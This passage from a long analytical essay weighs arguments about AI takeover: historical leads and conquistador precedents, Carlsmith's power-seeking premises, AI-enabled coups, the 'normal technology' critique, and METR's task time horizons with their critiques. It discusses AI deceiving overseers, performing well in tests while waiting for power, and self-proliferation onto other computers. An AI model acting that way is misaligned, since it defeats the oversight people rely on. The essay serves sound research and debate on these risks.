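Kokotajlo argued from military history that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He expressed this in Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. One commenter objected that a Germany sent back to 1910 would soon lose most of its fighting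 strength, because nobody there could supply what its army needed. Elo does put countries on a single scale, but the scale measures who would win, and it works only if the country that beats the second-best also beats the third.

If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. Technology projects often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would be able to take over at 30% or more, even if AI developed gradually.

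He wrote that a six-month lead would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own range of speeds implies 5 to 50 years. Six months would match the necessary 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as it was then.

Kokotajlo found a much bigger problem himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project gains 10 important ideas a year, a leader with 30 ideas that the others lack is three years ahead. Once every project gains 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead.

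Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90% of the acceleration for both cars, as public discoveries might for rival projects, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Similarly, a country that is 1.7% ahead in drone production has a six-month lead when production doubles every twenty years. If production grew much faster and the country stayed 1.7% ahead, its lead would shrink to about two days.

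Fast progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable but also tends to shorten leads. Kokotajlo still believed leads could be decisive, especially if one company did about 30% of the strategically relevant research. A commenter suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure this would be enough to preserve a lead.

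The simpler version of the argument remains popular. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years "on superintelligence" to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. But the coalition only drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, and the Iraqi government stayed in power for another twelve years. Politicians have also adopted the idea. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark to the United Nations that September: "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins".

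### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* gives sixteenth-century examples of small forces that won and kept control. It describes how Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and how Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo doubted that better weapons could fully explain these victories. He thought the invaders also had more practice at conquest, since the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for a century and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

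Kokotajlo wanted to show that a group could take over a region without first being stronger than everyone in it combined. The argument doesn't assume that the Spanish were more intelligent than the Aztecs.

Matthew Barnett replied that smallpox was the main cause, citing historians such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. The disease killed the Inca emperor and his heir, set off a civil war, and by some estimates killed 60% to 90% of the Incas within a few years. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century.

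Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that a 90% loss of strength would mean the Spanish still beat opponents 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. The second answer assumes that a society with a tenth of its people has a tenth of its strength. Barnett had argued that such a society can barely function, because its chain of command has collapsed. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given after he had read some of the history, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

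Other commenters thought Kokotajlo had underrated technology, and one cited a military historian who considered Native American weapons thousands of years behind. Another mentioned Japan, which faced a large technological gap in the 1850s but modernised and kept its independence. Three successful conquests show that such things happen but not how often attempts fail.

Native allies matter at least as much as disease. According to one discussion, they made up about 98% of Cortés's army, so "a few hundred men" misdescribes the winning side. Kokotajlo replied under Grace's notes that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which had an AI adviser that somehow ended up in charge. This seems to be the most useful part of the comparison because it explains how a weak newcomer could gain power. But Cortés's allies didn't know what was coming,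 while people have been warning one another about AI for decades.

### What a machine would need

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, gave a more careful description of the dangerous machine in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He was concerned with systems that have these properties:

- **Advanced skills.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion.
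- **Planning.** They make and carry out plans to reach their objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model is accurate enough to represent what they would gain from having power over people.

"Some tasks" is a far weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", and it needs no common score. Carlsmith then broke the route to disaster by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held:

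$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%$$

The premises, in order, are that such systems become feasible; that people have strong incentives to build them; that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive; that some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage; that this grows until humanity permanently loses power; and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. The second 40%, his estimate for the fifth premise, concerns the gap between capability and power. He thought that even if machines sought power and did more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, people would more likely than not keep control.

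A person could also supply the planning and strategic awareness. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could do so without them. A leader might insist on systems loyal only to him, a developer might hide loyalties in systems that an army later adopts, or a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

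This account explains more convincingly how capability becomes power, because the plotters start inside institutions that already have power. But it describes a human taking control rather than an AI. The two dangers overlap when machines have replaced the people who could refuse to cooperate, because an AI with its own aims would then also face less resistance.

### Power comes from tools

Critics of AI risk can also use the distinction between capability and power, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their whole case on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they reject the drawing that ranks species by intelligence, much as Kelly did. But they mainly argue that the important question is about power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence.

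Modern people can alter the Earth's climate, unlike their distant ancestors, though human brains have hardly changed. The added power came almost entirely from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, and AI is one more tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI should therefore be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than those people.

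They represent the fear of AI takeover as a causal chain:

$$\text{more capability} \longrightarrow \text{more power} \longrightarrow \text{loss of control}$$

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so people have to stop either capability from leading to power or power from leading to harm. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first is impossible, because a capable enough machine will acquire power whatever anyone does. They therefore work on the second, trying to give powerful machines aims that suit us. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power. An AI might know how to run an electrical grid better than any engineer, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it.

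Engineers can give a system only the access it needs for its task, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. These methods don't depend on the system having benign goals. They also don't require a person to approve every decision, which the pair think would either lose the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve decisions without checking them. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, they recommend better email filters and browser protections, because a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer's request from a thief's.

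They give a similar answer to the fear that a machine would follow an order too literally. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted some quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has handled unimportant ones well.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to gain influence slowly, because companies have to turn a new method into products, people have to start using them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of World Bank slides by Narayanan, illustrates these stages with language models, AI code editors, individuals making their own simple apps, and a later world of extremely personalised software.

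Each stage has its own delays. Factory owners saw little gain from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around it. Safety concerns add further delay. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice, in part because one clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't be allowed to learn by crashing millions of times, whereas the program AlphaZero learned to beat everyone at chess within hours by playing itself.

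The essay's figures on AI use are now out of date. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Still, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel told a panel of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

Slow adoption by hospitals and factories is weaker evidence about a takeover than about the economy, because a machine seeking power wouldn't need most of the economy to adopt it and might need only a few important systems. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it is secret and has unusual dynamics. That is a serious omission in an answer to people whose central examples are battleships, tanks and conquistadors. A government might also connect a machine to real military power because a rival had done so first.

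### Do better minds win?

Katja Grace had already questioned whether intelligence brings power in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022). She argued that humans overtook other animals by sharing and accumulating what they learned, rather than through individual cleverness, and that a clever person born without that inheritance would achieve very little. An AI that surpasses one human mind therefore hasn't necessarily surpassed humanity. An ambitious AI would face organised people with their own AI tools, including tools with no goals. Some tasks also leave little room to improve on human performance, and even where they leave more, greater intelligence may not outweigh an opponent's advantage in money, allies or trust.

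Language models share part of this advantage, since they learn from knowledge people have written down and, as Steinhardt pointed out, their copies can pool what they learn. Grace's points about money and trust are stronger. People own nearly everything, and most would rather deal with other people than with a machine whose aims they don't know. That could change if machines proved more reliable than the people they replaced.

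### How machines could get power anyway

Sotala had described several ways an AI could gain power in 2018, which are a good reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. People might hand power to an AI to make money or keep up with competitors, because they believed it deserved freedom, because they trusted it, or because they were desperate. Criminals and terrorists might release one deliberately. An AI could even be in charge while officially confined. For example, if a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, no manager would want to risk their job by ignoring it.

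Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulators can deal with the exceptions. This is plausible for machines that are obviously unreliable. It doesn't help with a machine that performs well in every test because it is waiting for more power, and the process they describe, in which AI moves into increasingly important jobs, would promote such a machine. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that defenders also have AI and can examine a system's internals, but their confidence depends on those methods working.

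Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI takeover, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this missed the point, because the humans in their comparison had training, data and AI tools, and would improve as the tools did.

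They are right that Alexander was comparing a different pair of competitors. But in chess, by their own account, a human with a computer can hardly do better than accept whatever the computer suggests. If other work became like that, "people acting with AI" would describe people approving decisions they couldn't improve. Those people would keep control only if they could still recognise a bad decision and refuse it.

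In 2026, some critics brought the argument back to ability. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) claimed that the only fundamental disagreement left was whether AI would eventually do everything humans can do, but better. If so, no jobs would remain for people, not even managing AIs. This is a claim about being better at every task, so it doesn't need a single scale, but it leaves out who would give the machines those jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum essay from the same year, uses the term "superintelligent AI" in its warning.

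### What the two authors changed

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view, since they had never argued that AI would stop improving. They thought their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it and a better design can't remove them. They also wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

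They have continued to separate ability from usefulness. A paper they wrote with others, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. An agent that usually succeeds but fails unpredictably may score well on accuracy and still be unfit to run anything important.

By July 2026, Narayanan was more cautious about self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave self-improving AI as an example. This was a concession, since the earlier version was supposed to hold even if AI improved itself. He still denied that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, and hoped that people and AI would together form a "co-superintelligence".

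In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study the bottlenecks between what AI can do and how society changes. They now treat alignment as one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses", though they consider society's resilience the most neglected part. They explicitly oppose "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks.

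Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo about whether people will keep capable machines away from power, and whether the barriers will hold if the machines work against them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities may rise without limit, and Kokotajlo thinks a group can take over without being cleverer than its victims. Someone could take either side without deciding whether intelligence is one thing or many, so the dispute no longer has much to do with scales of intelligence. Carlsmith could accept the title of The Ezra Klein Show's October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, without changing any of his six premises.

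Decisive strategic advantage therefore answers the single-scale objection when it comes with a list of abilities and a believable route to power, as in Carlsmith's version. It supports the conclusion that AI could take control, with a probability that depends heavily on what people connect it to. Sotala's major strategic advantage and the work on coups shift the concern from AI takeover to mass death and human dictators respectively, both of which are bad enough to deserve attention. Aschenbrenner's lead "on superintelligence" relies on the single scale again, unless he says which weapons and skills the leader would have.

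## Task time horizons

All the restatements so far depend on machines that can see a long job through, such as running a research project or keeping a conspiracy going for months. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tracks progress towards such machines by the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, without asking how smart the system is. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, not the time the machine takes.

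Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had proposed something similar in 2023, when he defined general AI relative to an amount of time. A system is a "one-hour AGI" if it beats most human experts at most intellectual tasks when the experts get an hour for each. A one-month AGI has to beat experts who get a month. This definition replaces the single threshold of "human level" with a series of thresholds. It needs no total score, only a count of the tasks on which the machine beats the experts, but people would still have to agree on a list of tasks. METR put the idea into practice, according to *BRIDGE* (2026), with a list of mostly software tasks.

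### Timing people, then machines

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Time a person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Picking out which of four files is a shell script |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Writing a program that converts data to a new format, after working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
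| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Training GPT-2 to act as a chatbot |

METR then timed people on the tasks. Most were software engineers, machine learning engineers or security specialists, with about five years' experience on average. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. METR set a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. For 21 tasks without usable times, researchers estimated the length. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

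AI systems succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the team fitted a falling curve to each system's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ the length of the task, $h$ the system's time horizon, and $\beta$ how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of the length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

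If $\beta$ is 1, the odds of success equal the horizon divided by the task's length. For a system with a one-hour horizon, an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the task must be a quarter of the horizon, or 15 minutes. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, so the task must be about 36 seconds long.

These figures depend on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which the system has a constant chance, in each minute of the task, of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as in radioactive decay.

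| Chance of success | Longest task, METR's curve with $\beta = 1$ | Longest task, half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 52 seconds |

In METR's data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so real systems were about as unreliable as the example or somewhat worse. But nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

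People also misread the 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results and answers to common questions, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. The 50% is an average, and a system's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of those outcomes.

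METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could divide them up. So a developer can't lengthen a model's time horizon just by running more copies on separate problems.

### A doubling every seven months

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were shorter but grew at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

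| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

METR published these figures at different times and revised its methods in between, so small differences between them mean little. The error bars are very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

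Kwa cares more about how fast time horizons grow than about any single model's horizon. A set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon, so the errors partly cancel in comparisons between models. Growth may have sped up, however. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, doubling every three and a half months.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks. The seven-month trend would also have been too low. Extended from o3's 110 minutes, it gives about five hours for February 2026, slightly below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

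### Running out of long tasks

By then the models were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, which considerably narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. But only 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The longest task was still 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

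*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set also had few tasks in the range that mattered for most of 2025, with only 14 between one and four hours long. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train its models for them, perhaps without meaning to.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Its software had penalized steep curves, a common way to keep a fit from following random noise. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. Removing it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

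Alexander Barry examined the remaining problems in a note for METR that month. In one test, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently. Removing them makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The set had so few long tasks that there was little data to constrain the other end of the curve.

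Barry also found that Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when he left out METR's public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and most other models' horizons changed by less than 10%. Task lengths are also uncertain. Barry estimated that the time one person took was usually within a factor of three of a task's true length, and a researcher's guess within a factor of four. Correcting for this uncertainty might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%.

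These are fairly small corrections to the trend. The difference between 12 hours and 7 is less than one doubling, so it moves the line by about five months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. People also failed nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, and METR left those attempts out when it calculated how long the tasks take. Accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

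In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a subtler problem by comparing their estimates of how hard each task was for AI with how long it took people. Difficulty mostly rose with length, but tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

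### From a trend to a takeover

Kwa and colleagues connect long horizons to danger only loosely, mentioning that capable enough systems could develop weapons of mass destruction, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a full story. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in 2027 and speeds up AI research until it produces superintelligence. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

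If horizons keep doubling, at some point AI will be able to do the work of a company's best programmers. The forecasters used the trend to help estimate when this first step would come. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a sceptic's post from 2025, reports that some of *AI 2027*'s authors have said METR's paper wasn't the main basis for their predictions. The post's writer has since added, "It looks like I was wrong!"

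The forecasters also thought that doublings might get faster. An AI that could do everything people can would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. If every doubling took seven months, no system would ever get there, but if each one takes a little less time than the last, infinitely many can fit into a finite period. Suppose the next doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. The whole series takes

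$$D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{1-r}$$

months. With $D = 6$ and $r = 0.9$, that is five years. With $r = 0.95$, it is ten. Nobody has enough data to tell these values of $r$ apart. Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for accelerating growth, but he points out that changing this one setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move its date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The accelerating curve did badly at first. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that it showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Barry's figures put Opus 4.6 at roughly 70 minutes in February 2026, still far below the curve. Yet in November, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged events to be several months ahead of the scenario, because METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about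 twice as fast as before. Horizons may also have caught up by then, but METR's old tasks could no longer show it. Anyone who judged the scenario by horizons at the start of the year would have concluded that it was running late.

### The choice of tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, who had questioned Aaronson's example of a sped-up Einstein, thought the vertical axis of METR's chart made no sense. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, they praised the technical work and the quality of the software problems, but argued that the time a task takes depends on many things besides its difficulty. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer. They thought anyone could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half right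 on each. If so, GPT-4's four-minute horizon would depend on which tasks METR happened to choose.

They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for about five years. An average of those times would not measure how hard it is to write a song.

METR largely agrees with Marcus and Davis about the level of the horizon. It describes the horizon as a property of both a model and a set of tasks, and it never claimed that a system with a one-hour horizon can do everything a person can do in an hour. Marcus and Davis blame METR's own publicity and excited readers for that impression. However, they go too far in concluding that nobody can use the chart to predict anything. A different set of tasks would give GPT-4 a different horizon, but it would probably shift the next model's horizon in the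 same direction, and the growth between them might hardly change. On software, at least, later progress was faster than the trend predicted.

### Who did the timing?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the data in more detail. METR recruited many of its testers through its staff's professional contacts, and Witkin calculates that each task had only about three successful attempts. METR paid testers \$50 to \$100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so most would have earned more by working slowly. The testers also lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

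Witkin's best evidence comes from an experiment in METR's own paper. METR gave outside contractors real problems from its codebase, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. If the same gap applied to Opus 4.6's twelve-hour tasks, an engineer who knew the code would need between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

METR answers that the horizon describes what a newcomer could do, such as a freelancer or someone in their first week on the job. In the same experiment, the AI systems performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times. The measure is therefore consistent, but much less useful for forecasting when AI will replace people who have been in a job for years.

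Slow testers would not change the doubling time if they stretched every task by the same factor. Witkin argues that the error probably grows with task length, because specialists can't save much time on a ten-second task but might save days on a long one. That is a good point, and its effect can be estimated. The time horizon grew from GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes, a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings in about 74 months. If specialists would do the longest tasks ten times as fast and the shortest no faster, the factor would fall to 330, or 8.4 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 6.3 months to 8.8. Progress would look noticeably slower but still exponential.

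Witkin also worries that models had seen many of the tasks in training. He identified 35 of the groups of related tasks that METR took from HCAST, and 21 of them had public tasks or solutions. Barry's test, which left out the public tasks, suggests this exposure usually makes little difference, though Opus 4.6 was a large exception.

Realism is a harder problem for METR. A program can mark all its tasks, few penalize a single mistake, and none involve working with anyone else. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness" using 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or changing surroundings. Witkin notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline. Kwa and colleagues had already reported that success was rising at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks. But even the messier tasks were fairly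 tidy, since a program had to be able to mark them.

In the comments at Transformer, which published the essay, one reader argued that the chart must contain some information and asked how much it should change people's minds. Witkin answered that "the proper update is zero", because there was too much noise to learn anything except that AI was improving at software engineering. This is too strong, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found a stable doubling time using the same flawed human times. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that stronger testers had taken the harder tasks, however, which is the kind of bias that concerned Witkin.

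### Is difficulty a length of time?

Adam Scholl is worried about AI but thinks the time horizon measure is confused. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), he observes that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but nobody would say Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading Vladimir Putin to end a war are difficult in different ways, and Scholl doubts that time is a common unit for their difficulty.

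This is Kelly's single-scale objection, applied to tasks instead of minds. Even for software, METR has to decide how much each task counts. It gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones, which is sensible, but so are other weightings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel made the same complaint about any overall score for intelligence.

Scholl proposes testing the idea on people. If a time horizon measures the ability to act effectively in the world, it should help explain why Isaac Newton achieved more than other physicists, and Scholl can't see how it would. A commenter replied that a good measure for AI needn't work for humans, giving the example of working memory, which explains a lot about differences between people but might explain nothing about aliens who all had far more than they needed.

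METR's own results support Scholl more than this reply does. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. If Opus 4.6 had the same gap, its twelve-hour horizon would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes on such tasks. He puts the horizon of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR also found little connection between how long video-understanding tasks took people and how often AI succeeded at them. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs, which ought to reflect the hours involved, didn't predict success either. A claim that an AI has a twelve-hour horizon is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

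### A trend without a theory

Other readers defended the chart by setting aside the question of what it measures. One of Scholl's commenters compared it to scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in language models' prediction errors as developers use more computation. Lower errors made models useful for many tasks, although nobody had a theory that explained why. On this view, a time horizon could be a useful predictor without being a natural kind, the philosophical term for a category that exists in nature regardless of how people label it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* goes a little further and treats the strikingly clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

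Scholl accepts that odd measures sometimes predict well, but doubts that this one does. Scholl likens forecasting world-changing AI from everyday software tasks to predicting the Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records, or judging the ability to discover new mathematics by skill at grocery shopping. The mathematical comparison has held up poorly, because in 2026 general-purpose models from the companies whose software horizons had been growing fastest also proved famous conjectures. In that case, skill at everyday software tasks did improve along with the ability to discover new mathematics.

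But a computer can check a mathematical proof, and Scholl had also predicted that AI would do best on work that computers can check. Companies can train a model directly on any task that a program can mark, and a program can mark all of METR's tasks. This could weaken the link between time horizons and other abilities. Shoe size predicts a child's vocabulary quite well because both grow with age, but it would stop doing so if parents bought bigger shoes to improve their child's vocabulary.

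METR has started to test how far the link holds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) assessed models on longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble deciding what to work on in AI research, which *AI 2027*'s machines would have to take over. However, a few weak results don't show that models are improving slowly at such work, since they were once just as bad at programming.

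Within software, METR's measure doesn't require anyone to rank minds by intelligence, but it still turns out to be a single scale. Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and after rescaling, the ability numbers matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is an exact match). A single scale is adequate for conclusions about software, because models that do well on some of METR's tasks tend to do well on the others, so one number summarises them quite accurately. It supports the forecast that AI will soon do month-long programming projects, which matters a great deal but is a different question from whether AI could take control.

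*AI 2027* reaches a takeover by assuming that AI which is good at software will also gain the judgement needed for research and the persuasion and strategy needed for a takeover. Without a separate argument for that assumption, the forecast again relies on a single scale of ability, measured in hours instead of IQ points. Automated research might provide the argument if, as Bostrom thought, AI that was good at programming could find ways to build the abilities it lacked. But the conclusion would then depend on whether it could, which no horizon measured on software tasks can show. METR could measure horizons separately for hacking, persuasion and the other skills a takeover would require, and its results so far suggest that they would differ enormously.

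## Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities

Large AI developers already test their models separately for hacking, help with weapons and other abilities that could do great harm, and they can do this without deciding how intelligent a model is overall. A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of one such ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential early list of dangerous capabilities. The team included Christiano and Kokotajlo, and people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper lists nine abilities: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, situational awareness (for example, knowing when people are testing it), and self-proliferation (escaping onto other computers, earning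 money and running more AI systems). The list includes all six of Bostrom's "superpowers" in some form, but does not attribute them to a superintelligence.

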